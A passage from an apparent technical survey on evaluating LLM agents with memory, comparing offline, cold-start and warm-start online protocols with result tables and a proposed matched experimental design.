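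If the batch agent has its complete memory from the first test task, the stream agent is at a disadvantage because it starts empty. So even if repeated runs confirmed the difference, that wouldn't establish that incremental updates produce a worse memory, as Zhao and colleagues suggest they do. On the invented learning curve, a stream of 134 tasks averages 53.0% while its final state scores 58.6%. That gap of 5.6 points is nearly as large as the one in *MemTools*, even though the updates do no harm. Freezing the stream agent's final memory and testing it on other tasks would show whether the memory is worse or just wasn't available from the start.

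### Warm starts as a third condition

A warm start combines parts of both protocols, so experimenters should report it separately from an online test that starts empty (a cold start). *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, treats it as a separate setup called offline-to-online evaluation. The result depends on where the initial state came from. One system in the survey builds its initial memory from some of a benchmark's tasks and continues on the rest. In another experiment, the same system carries memory from one benchmark to different ones.

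An agent can begin the test with an empty or a learned state, and it can update that state during the test or leave it alone. This gives four conditions:

| Initial state | No updates during the test | Updates during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Stateless baseline | Cold-start online test |
| Learned offline | Frozen offline test | Warm-start online test |

Running all four on the same tasks shows what the offline lessons add and what further learning adds to them. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DELTAMEM* for three memory systems, on the 140 familiar-room tasks of ALFWorld and 194 simulated science experiments from the ScienceWorld benchmark. Their own system, DeltaMem, stores a general procedure and records only how each new case differs from it. The next table shows their results beside the earlier examples. Its first row uses the invented curve with 100 training tasks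 and 100 test tasks.

| Method and tasks | Stateless | Cold start | Frozen | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented learning curve | 40.0 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| ACE, AppWorld average | 42.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, Mind2Web new tasks | 36.2 (MindAct) | 43.6 | 45.1 | 44.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, ALFWorld | 70.7 | 64.3 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| ReasoningBank, ALFWorld | 70.7 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
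| DeltaMem, ALFWorld | 70.7 | 85.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, ScienceWorld | 77.2 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| ReasoningBank, ScienceWorld | 77.2 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| DeltaMem, ScienceWorld | 77.2 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

Wang and colleagues note that the offline and online gains of Agent Workflow Memory aren't additive when the agent uses both sets of workflows. That alone doesn't indicate a problem. The gains on the invented curve aren't additive either, because the agent already has many of the lessons it could learn online.

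On the curve, however, the warm start is still the best of the four conditions, whereas it was never the best in the six comparisons by Tan and colleagues. Agent Workflow Memory did better with its workflows frozen, and DeltaMem when starting from nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that old workflows make the new ones worse and less useful. Tan and colleagues similarly attribute Agent Workflow Memory's drop on ALFWorld to conflicting changes.

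DeltaMem's cold-start lead is harder to explain, since its offline memory came from ALFWorld's training split, which has 3,553 tasks. A large memory may make it harder to retrieve the right entry. The lead could also be due to chance, since on ALFWorld it is eight tasks, or about 1.2 standard errors. Repeating the runs would be more useful than proposing another explanation.

When a warm start does help, most of the benefit should come early. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a related comparison on a stream of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent's controller, which decides how to use and maintain the memory, started with either preset values or zeros. With the preset values, the agent solved 46.7% of the first 30 tasks, compared with 33.3% from zero. On the remaining 104 tasks, the rates were 74.0% and 73.1%. Four of the five extra successes came in the first 30 tasks. Over a long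 enough stream, this advantage would barely raise the average success rate, but the earliest users would still notice it.

### A matched comparison

To compare the protocols fairly, experimenters need to hold the other conditions constant. Suppose they have 400 tasks from one source. They could proceed like this:

1. Put 200 tasks in a learning set and reserve the other 200, with all variants of a template in the same set.
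2. Give an offline and an online learner the same learning tasks, the same feedback and the same compute.
3. Score the online learner's first attempt at each learning task.
4. Freeze both final states and test them on the reserved tasks.
5. Run one stateless baseline on all 400 tasks.
6. Repeat everything with several task orders, starting from an empty state each time.

For some methods, this design removes the difference between the offline and online learners. If ACE makes one pass through the same tasks in the same order with the same feedback, its offline and online runs are the same procedure, and their final playbooks differ only by chance. The stream score and the held-out score then measure the same learner. The final states can differ systematically only if the method learns differently in the two modes, as Agent Workflow Memory does. Offline, it reads all the training examples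 for a website in one prompt, while online it extracts workflows from one attempt at a time.

Extra passes are harder to match. An offline learner that goes through 200 tasks five times makes 1,000 attempts, while the online learner makes 200. Experimenters could limit the offline learner to one pass, or let the online learner retry each task four times after its first attempt is scored. With the retries, both learners would make 1,000 attempts, but only the offline learner could return to an early task with lessons from later ones. Attempts also vary in length, so tokens or time are worth measuring as well. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* uses wall-clock time.

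When a method uses extra compute, its baseline may need extra compute too. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) compares an online memory method with offline training. Because the method uses extra compute to choose among its memories, the researchers also test a baseline that generates two answers and uses a verifier to pick one.

*Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) is a good example of how to vary the order of problems. It runs a language model with memory through 654 prediction problems in ten orders, five random and five that place problems about the same material or process next to each other. Every variant of the method receives the same problems, so the experimenters can compare variants within each order. The grouped orders show whether the method depends on related problems appearing close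 together.

Most studies do much less because of the cost. Zhao and colleagues tested the memory controller OMCE with one order per benchmark and one run per method, citing the price of model calls. In the matched design with five orders, the online learner would make 2,000 attempts, counting the held-out test but no retries, compared with 200 in an ordinary online test on the same learning set. An offline learner with five passes would make 6,000, and five runs of the baseline would add another 2,000.

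A company deciding whether a trained agent should keep learning after deployment can run a smaller experiment. If it already has a training set with correct answers, it can use them in training, because it doesn't need to make the protocols equal. It can then run the frozen and warm-start conditions on the same sample of its own requests, in several orders. During the test, the warm-start agent should receive only the feedback that will be available after deployment.
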